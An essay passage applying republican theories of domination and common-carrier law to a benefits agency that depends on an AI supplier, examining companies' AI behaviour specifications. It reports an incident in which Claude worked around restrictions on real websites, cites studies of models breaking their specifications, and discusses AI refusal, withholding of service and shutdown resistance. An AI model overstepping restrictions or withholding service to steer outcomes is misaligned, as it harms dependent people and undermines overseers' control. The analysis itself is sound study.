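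Modern republicans largely follow Harrington. A tax still interferes with taxpayers, but the collector cannot double it out of spite, and taxpayers can vote out the government that set it. Taxpayers are in roughly the same position as the drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet.

Harrington called the citizens of Lucca free because fixed laws governed them and because they made those laws themselves. An AI company may publish clear rules that nobody outside the company helped to write, so it matters whether fixed rules alone are enough to make people free.

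### Lovett and Pettit on rules

Lovett's early work implies that they are. It says, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that power dominates when it isn't "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals" that everyone concerned knows about. Lovett imagines a society in which one group has gained most of the power and uses it as it likes, for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge it and ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees because the rules will still favour it. Lovett thinks this reduces domination, although the weaker groups have no say in the content of the rules.

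A hospital ward shows the attraction of this view. If the manager decides each evening which visitors to admit, patients have a reason to please the manager. In *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, O'Shea suggests a written policy on who may visit and under what conditions, and notes that clear rules can make patients less inclined to defer to staff. Similarly, precise legal criteria for compulsory treatment would make it less arbitrary in Lovett's sense, even if doctors imposed it just as often.

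The view also implies that apartheid might have stopped being a system of domination if the South African government had kept strictly to explicit rules. Lovett accepted this at the time, and could still condemn apartheid as oppressive. But it is strange to say that people have no master when others decide by law where they may live and give them no vote.

Pettit avoids this result by requiring that the people subject to a power share control of it. In Lovett's story they don't, so the ruling group still dominates them after it has written down its rules. Although nobody can break the rules at will, the group can still write them at will, which O'Shea describes as subjection to an arbitrary will at a "second-order level".

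Pettit's requirement is harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most citizens of a large state do not control it in any meaningful way. Republicans could ask for a fair share of control instead, but fairness is a moral idea, and Pettit wants to define freedom without moral judgements. A claimant who shared control of an AI's rules with hundreds of millions of other people would hardly notice their share.

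In Lovett's later work, any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might reduce domination. The encyclopedia describes a society that still lets A put B in the stocks but no longer lets A whip B. B is still badly off, but A alone no longer decides what happens to B. This account of how domination can lessen seems right, and Pettit can accept it while denying that B is free.

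The disagreement narrows when the powerful party is a company that can rewrite its own rules. Suppose the maker promises to withdraw the AI only from customers who are 60 days late in paying, and a court would enforce the promise. The claimants' association could publish its harsh report without worrying, because criticism is not a ground for withdrawal. But if the maker could change the rule on 30 days' notice, the association would have reason to be careful again. Even if the agency began switching suppliers on the day the notice arrived, the switch would take another eight months after the service stopped, and claimants would miss 14.4 million payments.

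Lovett asks for rules that constrain power *reliably*, and a rule does not do that if the powerful party can rewrite it in a month. He should therefore want somebody else to control amendments too, or at least a delay before they take effect that is long enough for the agency to leave. Pettit would also want the agency and its claimants to have a say in the amendments.

Both would reject a mere promise. Lovett denied that the powerful can reduce domination at all by regulating themselves. A behaviour specification that its maker alone writes, interprets and enforces is a form of self-regulation, however conscientious the maker is.

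### Fuller's test and three additions

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, a king who sets out to reform his country's legal system but fails to make any law. Rex decides cases one by one without general rules, then writes a code and keeps it secret. His later attempts are retroactive, incomprehensible, contradictory, impossible to obey, or changed too often for anyone to keep up. When he finally produces a decent code, he ignores it in his own judgments. Fuller concluded that laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to follow and reasonably stable, and that officials must act in line with them.

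Lovett's ruling group could meet all eight requirements while serving its own interests. A republican test should therefore also cover whether someone independent of the power holder enforces the rules, whether the people affected can challenge the use of the power, and whether anyone outside controls amendments.

Behaviour specifications fit this test a little awkwardly because they are addressed mainly to the model rather than to the people it affects. They resemble a government's instructions to its tax inspectors, which protect taxpayers only if the inspectors obey them and the government cannot quietly tell the inspectors to do something else.

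### Refusal, power and shutdown in three specifications

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and priorities the company wants Claude to have. Claude may act as a "conscientious objector" and decline instructions, even Anthropic's own, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or resist shutdown to get its way. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, much as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. It warns that a refusal can be unsafe if Claude uses it as leverage for wider influence, and says that Claude should object in order to avoid taking part rather than to steer the outcome.

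This warning comes closer than anything else in the three documents to the republican worry about withheld service. An AI that heeded it might refuse to profile claimants, but would not threaten to stop their payments to make the agency give up profiling. The constitution offers less protection against a complete stop. It lists a few things Claude must never do, and Anthropic notes that refusing to act never conflicts with that list. An AI that stopped all 1.9 million payments would therefore break none of these absolute rules, although it would go against Anthropic's advice that being unhelpful has real drawbacks.

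OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's most basic rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users'. A model may not adopt goals of its own such as self-preservation, "evading shutdown" or gathering resources, and may not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. If it has doubts about an action, it can decline and explain why, but should not otherwise try to steer events. An AI that followed these rules would be unlikely to withhold service to force the agency to act on a principle. The rules would protect the agency less if OpenAI itself ordered the AI to stop serving it.

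Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code ranks above operators' policies, which rank above users' preferences. Operators are the organizations that build products with Microsoft's models, so the benefits agency would be one. Its claimants' preferences would rank third if they used the AI themselves, but most of them don't.

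Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, AI models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. They must also not hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). A model "will fail in its task if success would meaningfully violate the code", in Hennis's words. Such rules are meant to address concern that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026).

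All three companies worry mainly about models doing too much, so their rules usually treat stopping as the safe choice. Microsoft's draft, for example, requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition. Once that condition is met, a model may not continue or restart until somebody renews its authorization. Suppose the benefits AI's authorization ran out at midnight on 31 March while the official responsible for renewing it was on holiday. The AI would stop, as the code requires, and claimants would miss about 60,000 payments for each day the official was away. Hennis warns organizations that a model refusing to finish a job may be "working exactly as designed".

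The rules also cover only how models behave and don't limit a company's decision to withdraw one. A company could shut down a model that had fully followed its specification, and a model that accepted shutdown, as the rules require, would do nothing to keep the payments going.

The table applies the test to the three documents together.

| Requirement | Do the documents meet it? | What would claimants still need? |
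|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Publication of any further guidance that affects payments |
| General | Largely, within the models each one covers | Assurance that the agency's own model is among them |
| Prospective | Largely, since they guide future conduct | Warning before a new model brings new rules |
| Clear | On shutdown, yes; on when to refuse, less so | A list of the grounds for stopping payments |
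| Consistent | Partly | A known way to settle conflicts between principles |
| Possible to follow | Mostly | Staff who can take over when the AI must refuse |
| Stable | Not very, because the makers revise them as they learn | A fixed period before changes apply |
| Matched by conduct | Partly | Regular checks on the AI they depend on |
| Independent enforcement | No | A court or regulator able to order a remedy |
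| Right of challenge | No | A tribunal that hears claimants |
| Outside control of amendment | No | A vote or veto for people outside the company |

A buyer could misjudge whether a code meets the requirement of generality. Hennis points out that Microsoft's code does not extend to other companies' models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. An agency that bought its AI from Microsoft might assume the code applied when another company had made the model.

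Microsoft's draft was also not yet in force. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company was not using it to train models and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

### Whether models follow the rules

Rex's last failure was to ignore his own code, and AI models similarly sometimes fail to follow their developers' specifications. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements drawn from those specifications. They generated prompts aimed at each statement and had AI models judge the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

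In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for the source of such problems by giving 12 leading models scenarios in which they had to give up one reasonable principle to satisfy another. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong divergence often pointed to a fault in the specifications, such as principles that contradict each other or ambiguous wording that makes a rule hard to follow faithfully.

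These studies used prompts that targeted particular rules or conflicts, so their figures don't show how often an AI would break its rules while processing ordinary claims. The tested models are also now old. But even a low rate matters in a large system. If the benefits AI wrongly refused one payment in a hundred, it would refuse 19,000 a month. The agency's clerks could make those payments if somebody noticed the errors.

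Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Claude carried on when it should have stopped, which is almost the opposite of withholding service. But claimants need the AI to follow the rules about stopping as well as the rules about continuing, and a model that disregards a restriction in order to finish a task gives them less reason to trust any of its rules. The benefits agency might still find the failure reassuring, because an AI that works around obstacles seems unlikely to abandon its claimants over a small one.

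### Whether a wise AI needs fixed rules

These failures could be a reason to give AI better judgement instead of better rules. Plato makes the classic case for this in the *Statesman*, where the main speaker, a visitor from Elea, compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when someone has found a better way. The visitor also describes a doctor who leaves written instructions for a patient, then comes home early from a trip and finds that the patient's condition has changed. It would be absurd for the doctor to stick to the instructions, and he argues that a ruler with real expertise should be just as free to depart from the law.

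A wise and benevolent AI could examine every case afresh at any hour, like a doctor who never goes abroad and so has no need to leave written instructions. Anthropic has some sympathy with this view. Its constitution generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, judgement may be unreliable, or people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model.

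The argument works well for the claimant who missed a deadline because of a hospital stay. Republicans can accept a good deal of discretion in such cases. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* calls for decisions about access to care to have a consistent rationale that staff explain to patients, and for periodic reviews of whether decision-makers have the right amount of flexibility.

The agency could let the AI use its judgement on individual claims but fix the grounds and notice period for stopping service. The question of whether to keep paying claimants at all seldom comes up, but when it does it affects 1.8 million payments a month, and people have already promised that money to their landlords. They gain more from knowing the answer beforehand than from having a highly capable AI consider the question at the time.

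An absolute rule to keep paying would still be foolish, because the AI might discover that a criminal gang had invented 50,000 of the claimants. A better rule would let it hold back those payments for two days while a tribunal considered the evidence, and require it to pay everybody else in the meantime. Having to persuade a tribunal would hinder the AI little if it was right about the gang, and would reduce the harm if it was mistaken.

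A harder case is an AI so much wiser than the tribunal's members that they cannot follow its reasons. They would then sometimes overrule it wrongly, and claimants or taxpayers would suffer for it. Republicans have to accept some of these errors in order to keep control, and may reasonably disagree about how much error is acceptable. Plato's visitor partly supports them when he observes that cities, unlike hives, don't produce leaders whose superiority everyone can see at once, so people have to meet and write laws instead. A wise AI would also struggle to prove its wisdom, because the evidence about trained character is still thin.

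Rules cannot do everything, however. Nineteenth-century black American republicans wanted white Americans to change their attitudes as well as their laws. In his work on them, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melvin Rogers argues that external sanctions are necessary but cannot by themselves repair the denial of people's equal worth. Similarly, an AI could follow the rules and pay every claimant on time while treating them all as probable cheats. Its character would still matter to them, even if the law meant they did not need its goodwill to pay the rent.

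### Who enforces, hears and amends

The three specifications are already public and fairly general, and they contain some clear rules. This would be much of what Lovett asks for if somebody else enforced the rules, but at present the makers enforce them. When Claude acted outside its limits, Anthropic investigated and decided what to change, and the people whose websites were affected had no formal part in the process.

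The documents themselves give courts little to rely on. Microsoft's chain of command does not change obligations under law or contract, and the company calls its code a north star, not a guarantee of present performance. Hennis advises organizations to treat the code as evidence, not as a control. They can compare what the model does with the position stated in the code, and some of its rules are specific enough to test, such as the ban on hiding records of a model's actions from auditors.

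The agency could make the relevant rules legally binding by copying them into its contract. A court could then award damages if the AI concealed its actions. But the agency would have to write the most important clause itself, because none of the three specifications contains a promise to keep serving people who depend on a model. A statute could impose that duty on the maker directly, as legislatures have done for other essential services.

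Claimants would also need a way to object, which people managed by software often lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes algorithms that set workloads for warehouse and delivery workers and can cut their paid hours or dismiss them if they miss targets. The workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. A right of challenge would have to give people more than somewhere to send complaints. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* describes a republican ideal in which citizens can challenge what they see as arbitrary power and obtain impartial review, redress and a change of policy.

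O'Shea adds that bodies such as mental health tribunals should review the ability to interfere, not just its use. This power would be unusual for a court, which normally waits until someone has suffered harm or is about to. But it suits the case of the benefits agency, where the harm would be hard to repair. While payments were still arriving, the claimants' association could ask a tribunal to strike out a clause that lets the maker withdraw its AI on 30 days' notice. The tribunal would need to be able to bind the maker, and to keep working if the maker withdrew the AI.

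The makers have given up the least power over amendment. Microsoft asked the public for comments, but it decides which of them to adopt. Anthropic commits in its constitution to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect Claude. The claimants who depended on Claude for their rent would have no such commitment, so Claude would be closer than they would be to having a say in its rules.

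Giving outsiders a veto over every change would be dangerous, because a maker that discovers its model can be misused may have to change the rules within hours. A government veto would also let ministers shape the behaviour of an AI that their critics use. The agency has a stronger claim to control the rules on withdrawing service. If those rules could change only after nine months, and only with the consent of both the agency's and the claimants' representatives, the maker could still fix a security hole overnight but could not add new grounds for withdrawal on its own.

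## Duties to serve, as imposed on common carriers and utilities

Earlier customers also needed the law's help to keep a supplier, as the benefits agency would. A medieval traveller who reached an inn after dark might have nowhere else to sleep, so English courts required innkeepers to take in anyone who could pay, as long as there was room. Ferrymen, millers and blacksmiths had similar duties, as did common carriers, which are businesses that transport goods or people for the public. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* traces how American law has decided when such businesses may exclude somebody. It cites *Jackson v. Rogers*, an English case of 1683, which established that a customer could sue a carrier for refusing to take goods.

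The judges' rulings had an effect that republicans want, though the judges were not applying a theory of freedom. An innkeeper owed the traveller a bed whatever his temper, and if a generous innkeeper turned surly and refused him, the traveller could go to court.

### The grain warehouses of Chicago

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to modern industry. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way east. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen suitable warehouses and agreed on prices every year. Illinois capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and required a licence. When a court fined the warehouse managers Munn and Scott $100 for operating without a licence, they argued that the law deprived them of their property without due process.

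Chief Justice Waite answered with a principle from the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Hale wrote that the owner of a wharf may normally charge whatever customers will agree to, but may charge only a reasonable rate if it is the port's only wharf. The Chicago firms had no legal monopoly, but Waite thought a "virtual" one was enough. He wrote that without a rule requiring reasonable charges, an owner "could make his rates at will, and compel the public to yield", which is the kind of power Pettit calls domination.

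Waite also thought it irrelevant that Munn and Scott had built their warehouse nine years before the law. On his reasoning, an AI maker could be regulated even if it was in business before the law. Justice Field dissented, calling the principle "subversive of the rights of private property". He had some reason to worry, since under Waite's principle a business can lose some control of its property just by becoming important to enough people.

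Under *Munn*, however, a warehouse barred from overcharging farmers could still close, because Waite accepted that owners could end the public's claim on their property by discontinuing its use. The ruling therefore doesn't address the benefits agency's main fear, which is that its supplier will close the service. A supplier free to do that could also threaten to do it unless the state lifted the cap on its prices.

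### Five duties

American law came to impose several duties on carriers and utilities, and each deals with a different way of withholding service.

The duty to serve all comers forbids a business to turn away a customer who can pay, and the duty not to discriminate unreasonably forbids it to single out some customers or attach conditions to their service. According to Sitaraman, a treatise on railroad law from the 1850s already listed political and religious ties among the grounds on which a railroad could not refuse a passenger. In an 1880 case about a woman whom a railroad had ejected from the ladies' car, the judge told the jury that a carrier must take "good, bad, and indifferent". Under such a rule, the AI's maker could not drop the agency in response to criticism of the company by the claimants' association.

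The duty to charge reasonable rates supports the first two duties, because a business could otherwise exclude people by charging more than they can pay. If the maker raised its price from $1 to $10 per payment, it would have to show that its costs justified the increase.

A full inn could turn travellers away, so a duty to serve needs a duty to keep enough capacity. Otherwise a supplier could escape its other duties by letting its equipment run down, and an AI company could do so by pleading a shortage of chips. Hale wrote that a ferryman must "give attendance at due times, keep a boat in due order", which also rules out slow or careless work.

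The last duty is not to abandon service without permission. It fills the gap in *Munn* and is the duty the agency needs most. Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a telecommunications carrier may not discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission certifies that this will not harm the public. Railroads once needed similar permission from the Interstate Commerce Commission to close a line to a city.

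| Duty | Withholding that it addresses | What a provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Serve all comers | Refusing a customer | Say that it has no capacity |
| Do not discriminate unreasonably | Conditions or reprisals aimed at one customer | Treat every customer equally badly |
| Charge reasonable rates | Raising the price because customers cannot leave | Pass on higher costs |
| Keep adequate capacity | Slow or careless work | Do the minimum |
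| Do not abandon service without permission | Stopping altogether | Persuade the regulator to agree |

### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Some legal scholars already defend utility regulation in republican terms. Rahman, in *Artificial Sovereigns*, argues that large technology companies hold state-like powers without the checks that apply to states, and calls this a threat of domination. His remedy is to make the power contestable, which may or may not require breaking it up. *From Private Bads to Public Goods* says a private company that controls access to something the public depends on has "arbitrary, dominating power". It considers this imbalance a problem "even if we trust companies to act benevolently", which is close to premise 3. But it is about Google and Facebook, and it proposes banning targeted advertising.

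Narechania and Sitaraman apply the utility tradition to AI itself in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies dominate the layers beneath applications. Among other things, they propose requiring cloud companies to accept all comers at uniform, published prices and applying similar rules to the large models that other businesses build on. They mainly want to protect competition, but an agency that buys AI would benefit from the same rules. The Open Markets Institute's *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public* also recommends regulating cloud computing as a utility. McNish (2026) updates the theory of natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several, to explain when nondiscrimination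 rules suit large technology companies and when other remedies do.

Lawmakers have been more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* describes the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies disclose more about how they build their largest models. Disclosure might help an agency choose a supplier, but it would not require the supplier to keep serving the agency.

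### Monopoly, speech and the limits of existing law

Adam Thierer, replying to an earlier essay by Rahman, objects that utility regulation has usually shielded companies from competition instead of protecting the public from them. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which let established American airlines run their industry as a cartel, keep rivals off their routes and push up fares. Economists call this regulatory capture. Thierer adds that technology companies that seemed unassailable, such as AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry, soon lost their position without such regulation.

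The second point doesn't help much, because a rival that overtakes the maker in ten years can't help the agency pay next month's benefits. The first is more serious because, as Sitaraman notes, rules against abandoning service generally came with an exclusive franchise or some other limit on competition. A railroad that had to keep running an unprofitable line wanted protection from rivals on its profitable ones. If an AI maker got similar protection in return for a duty to serve the agency, the agency's dependence on it would become permanent.

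A legislature could impose the duty without the franchise, but a small company might then avoid public contracts for fear of never being able to leave. The legislature could limit this harm by binding only companies whose customers can't replace them in time. The maker would then owe a duty to the benefits agency but not to a firm that uses the same AI to write its advertisements. Rahman (2018) suggests something similar in *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, which defines infrastructure by scale, necessity and vulnerability.

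American companies might also object that a duty to serve violates their freedom of speech. Florida passed a law that likened social media platforms to common carriers and limited their power to remove political candidates. Bhagwat (2022) rejects that comparison in *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers*. When a similar Texas law reached the Supreme Court, three justices considered the constitutional question unsettled, according to *What's in a Name* (2023). The Court's majority wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing what appears in a feed can be protected expression, though it sent the Florida and Texas cases back to the lower courts.

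The law professor Christopher Yoo thinks the label "common carrier" settles little. In a passage quoted in *Contemporary First Amendment Protections*, he says the key is whether a company exercises its own business and editorial judgement over what it carries. This helps the claimants, because an AI hardly expresses an opinion by sending somebody's rent money. A duty to write speeches for every political party would be much easier to challenge.

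Existing duties to serve probably do not cover AI. The Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules treated internet providers as common carriers and required them to handle all lawful traffic alike. The commission adopted the rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that broadband companies offer an "information service", which the Communications Act does not let the commission regulate as common carriage. An AI that assesses claims looks even more like an information service than a broadband connection does. The court was interpreting only that statute, so Congress could still impose a duty to serve by passing another. Claimants should want it to, because a rule that a commission can adopt and repeal every few years gives them little security.

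### An AI that may never refuse

A duty to serve takes power away from the maker, but it may give that power to whoever commands the AI. Suppose ministers tell the benefits AI to delay payments in districts that voted against them. If the duty were absolute, neither the AI nor its maker could refuse. When clerks made the payments, ministers would have needed many of them to comply, and somebody would probably have objected or told a newspaper. With an obedient AI, a minister and a few officials could delay the payments alone. Claimants would then depend on a government that could stop their money, as the company could before.

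Common carriers never had a duty to serve everyone. Sitaraman argues that American law has let businesses exclude people, but only for good reasons. In 1835, Justice Joseph Story heard a case about a steamboat company that had refused a passenger who meant to solicit customers on board for his carriage business. Story thought the company could exclude people who broke its reasonable rules, and could turn away a known thief, who would presumably be coming aboard to steal.

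The ministers resemble the thief, since they want to use the service against the people it serves. The AI also has a stronger case for refusing than the steamboat's operator had, because the AI would delay the payments itself, while the operator would only be carrying the thief.

Even so, the AI needs to refuse only the wrongful task. *Hoover v. McChesney*, an 1897 case about the post office, shows the difference. The Postmaster General had ordered that all mail be stopped for an investment company and its officers, whom he accused of running an illegal lottery. The court agreed that the government could keep fraudulent letters out of the mail, but held that cutting one of the officers off from the mail entirely, without due process, was unconstitutional. Similarly, the AI should be free to reject the order to delay payments, but not to stop serving the agency in protest.

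Some wrongful orders are harder to separate from the rest of the work. Ministers might, for example, add an unlawful test to the formula for every claim, so that the AI could not pay anybody without applying it. The least harmful response would be to keep paying under the previous formula until a court ruled, and the court could rule within days if the law required a quick hearing.

It is also hard to say who should decide whether an order is wrongful. The law alone is not a safe guide. After Reconstruction, Southern states first permitted and later required racial segregation on railroads and in other public places, and an AI that had to carry out every lawful instruction would have enforced it more thoroughly than any conductor. But if the AI followed only its own conscience, it could block a policy that voters had chosen, such as a stricter income test that it considered cruel.

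A reasonable compromise is to let the AI decline lawful tasks that would do serious harm, and leave the government free to find people willing to do them instead, as it had to before. This works well when a policy affects few people. The agency's clerks could handle 100,000 of the AI's payments a month if they dropped their other work, so a policy affecting 5,000 claimants could go ahead without the AI. A new income test for everybody would exceed their capacity, and the AI's refusal would amount to a veto until the agency had hired more staff. No wording of the duty would prevent this, because the veto results from the agency's dependence on the AI.

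### A duty with exceptions

A statute for the benefits agency might contain these rules.

1. The maker must supply the service, at a reasonable price and an agreed quality, to any public body whose essential work depends on it.
2. The AI may decline a task that is unlawful or would do serious harm, but must continue its other work.
3. The maker may withdraw the whole service only if the customer persistently fails to pay or seriously misuses it, if the system has become dangerous, or if the maker is closing that part of its business. Criticism, political opinions and refusal to change a policy are never grounds.
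4. The AI must give the agency its reasons for declining a task, and the maker must publish its reasons for any withdrawal.
5. The maker must give six months' notice of a withdrawal and let the customer correct any fault in that time.
6. The agency or the claimants may appeal to an independent tribunal. The service continues until the tribunal decides, unless there is immediate danger.

Most of these rules have precedents. Electricity customers in most American states can pay off a debt in instalments before the company disconnects them, and they generally have a right to a hearing. Claimants need more protection than those customers, because the agency would owe the unpaid bill. As long as the government is solvent, the maker should probably have to keep claimants' payments running and sue the government for the money.

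Six months' notice would reduce the period without service from nine months to three, if the agency began to switch suppliers at once. The claimants would still go three months without income, missing 5.4 million payments instead of 16.2 million. If the agency spent the first two months on an appeal and began switching only when it lost, the claimants would miss 9 million payments, so the notice period should not start until the tribunal has decided.

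With nine months' notice, all payments would be made if the replacement worked, and the maker would collect another $5.7 million in fees for the three extra months. A better rule would follow section 214 and require the maker to keep providing the service until a regulator is satisfied that the replacement works. The main argument for a fixed period is that a company losing money needs to know when it can stop.

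The exception for immediate danger could undo all of this. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, the student quotes the German jurist Carl Schmitt: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." A maker that could declare its own emergencies would keep the power to stop payments at will. It should therefore have to prove the danger to the tribunal within, say, three days. A false alarm would then delay about 180,000 payments, which is a serious harm but far smaller than the harm from an unchecked withdrawal.

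A duty to give reasons matters only if somebody tests those reasons. In 1922, an oil pipeline company told the Interstate Commerce Commission that it had to refuse small shipments because they would contaminate larger ones. The commission noticed that the same interests controlled the pipeline and its biggest customer, and did not accept the excuse. Travellers who challenge their place on the US government's no-fly list may not learn all the reasons for it, get no live hearing, and aren't told afterwards whether they are still on it. A tribunal that treated claimants this way would do little for their freedom.

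### The model or the maker

Since a fine has little effect on a model, the law should require the maker to provide a working service, whether the company's directors or the AI cause an interruption. The draft's second rule would apply to the AI through its training, and the maker could include it in the model's behaviour specification.

However, liability could push the maker to train its AI never to refuse a task. If the maker owed $100 for every payment that a refusal delayed, such training would be its cheapest protection, and ministers would then have an obedient tool. The maker should pay for refusals that the tribunal finds unjustified and for failures to restore the service, but not for justified refusals.

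Imposing a duty to serve on the AI's maker may not be enough, because the maker depends on its own suppliers. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler. If a cloud company did the same to the maker, the maker could not keep its promise to the agency. This is a good reason to extend duties to serve to cloud companies, as Narechania and Sitaraman propose. A foreign government could still order the maker to stop, as the American government did in June 2026, and a statute in the agency's own country could not prevent that.

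### Whether the regulator becomes the master

A regulator that can set the maker's prices, judge its excuses and permit it to leave would be the claimants' new master if it could use these powers as it pleased. In *Munn*, Waite wrote that people seeking protection against abuse by legislatures "must resort to the polls, not to the courts". Voting gives claimants little protection if most voters never need benefits.

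Rahman notes that when Americans created powerful agencies to oversee industry, they also developed administrative law to keep those agencies from acting arbitrarily. Companies have made good use of this protection. *The Public Law of Public Utilities* (2025) describes utilities' special constitutional right to challenge the substance of regulations. Claimants would need a comparable right, or the regulator would have more reason to fear a legal challenge from the AI's maker than from them.

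Pettit's call for separate centres of power applies to the regulator too. In the dialogue, his character also wants tribunals and appeal boards to hear many disputes away from parliamentary debate. For the AI, parliament would set the grounds for withdrawal, the regulator would investigate and the tribunal would decide. The maker would have to win over all three before it could abandon the claimants for a reason the law does not allow.

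Capture could still defeat the arrangement if the regulator came to see the industry as the maker does. The regulator might also never hear about abuses because, as Narechania and Sitaraman observe, businesses may be afraid to report a platform they depend on. A regulator of indispensable AI should therefore inspect the service without waiting for a complaint. Customers could also control the supplier themselves. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures restricted voting rights in turnpike, canal and bank companies so that customers who owned shares had more power. An AI company owned by the agencies that use it would have less reason to exploit them, although the claimants would still depend on the agencies to vote in their interest.

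Even a bad regulator would be easier for claimants to fight than the AI's maker, because they can pay their rent without the regulator. When American reformers grew frustrated with the Civil Aeronautics Board, they had it abolished, and airlines continued to operate without it.

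## Machiavelli on hired and borrowed troops

A law that obliges an AI's maker to keep serving the benefits agency is only as strong as the state that enforces it. Niccolò Machiavelli, an official of the Florentine republic until it fell in 1512, thought much the same of laws in general. In *The Prince*, written a year or so later, he argues that a state without good arms cannot have good laws, so he leaves the laws aside and asks whose soldiers a state should rely on. He wanted a state to rely on its own. He distrusted hired soldiers, and he distrusted borrowed ones even more, particularly if they fought well.

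### Mercenaries and auxiliaries

Mercenaries are soldiers a state hires, and in Machiavelli's Italy it usually hired them through a captain. Machiavelli calls them disunited, undisciplined and disloyal. They fight for a wage, which isn't enough to make them willing to die, so they serve happily in peacetime and run away when war comes. He complains that the captains had adopted rules of war that spared them effort and danger. They took prisoners instead of killing, released them without ransom, and did not attack towns at night or campaign in winter.

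Machiavelli thought a skilful mercenary captain was no safer than a useless one. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. Sforza won the battle of Caravaggio in 1448, then joined the Venetians against Milan.

Auxiliaries are troops borrowed from another ruler. Machiavelli writes in his *Discourses* on Roman history, in the chapter *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics*, that the lending ruler pays them and appoints their officers. They may be brave and disciplined, but the state that borrows them has "no authority over them".

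Machiavelli fears auxiliaries more than mercenaries because they already form a single body and obey someone else, so they can turn on their host at once. Mercenaries are a mixed group whom their employer recruits and pays, so even after a victory their captain needs time to gain enough authority over them to harm him. Machiavelli writes in *The Prince* that the great danger with mercenaries is their cowardice, and with auxiliaries their valour. A state that borrows auxiliaries faces ruin if it loses the war and is "their captive" if it wins.

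One of Machiavelli's examples is the Byzantine emperor John Cantacuzenus, who brought ten thousand Turkish soldiers into Greece in the fourteenth century to fight his neighbours. When the war ended they refused to leave, and Machiavelli says this began Greece's subjection to the Turks. Pope Julius II had better luck with the Spanish troops he borrowed to take Ferrara. The French beat them at Ravenna in 1512, but the Swiss unexpectedly drove the French away, so the pope was left at the mercy of neither the French nor the Spanish.

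Machiavelli's fullest example, in the *Discourses*, is Capua, where the Romans left two legions to protect the city from the Samnites. The soldiers enjoyed the idle life and plotted to seize the city, reasoning that its citizens did not deserve good things they couldn't defend. Rome had no part in the plot and stopped it. Machiavelli concludes that auxiliaries sometimes turn on their host on their ruler's orders and sometimes for their own ends. The benefits agency faces the same two possibilities, since the maker could withdraw the AI or the AI could refuse to work.

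He ends the chapter by saying that the more generously a state treats its neighbours, and the less it seems to want power over them, the more readily they put themselves under its power. If he is right, a benevolent AI might gain power faster than a grasping one, because institutions would see less reason to keep their distance.

### Captains whom nobody could dismiss

Some of the mercenaries Machiavelli describes were dangerous because their employers could not do without them. Hiero, whom the Syracusans put in charge of their army in the third century BC, found that he could neither keep his mercenaries nor let them go, so he had them all killed. Venice had a similar problem with Carmagnola, a general who had beaten the Duke of Milan and then seemed to lose interest in the war. The Venetians expected no more victories from him but feared losing what he had already won if they dismissed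 him, so they executed him in 1432.

Florence narrowly avoided the same difficulty with Paolo Vitelli, whom it sent to capture Pisa. Machiavelli thinks that if Vitelli had succeeded, Florence would have been helpless if he joined its enemies and would have had to obey him if he stayed. The benefits agency is in much the same position with its AI, except that it can't adopt Hiero's solution, because getting rid of the AI would stop the payments.

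The case of Queen Joanna II of Naples is closer to a withdrawal of service. Her captain, Francesco Sforza's father, left her undefended, and she had to turn to the King of Aragon to save her kingdom. An agency whose AI had just stopped providing service would be equally poorly placed to bargain with whichever supplier could start soonest.

Machiavelli also describes how a state becomes dependent in this way. After driving the English out of France, Charles VII built his own infantry. His son Louis XI abolished it and hired the Swiss, and the French cavalry grew so used to fighting beside them that it no longer expected to win without them. Machiavelli compares such mistakes to a wasting fever, which is easy to cure early on, when it is hard to detect. The agency made the same mistake as Louis when it let most of its clerks go.

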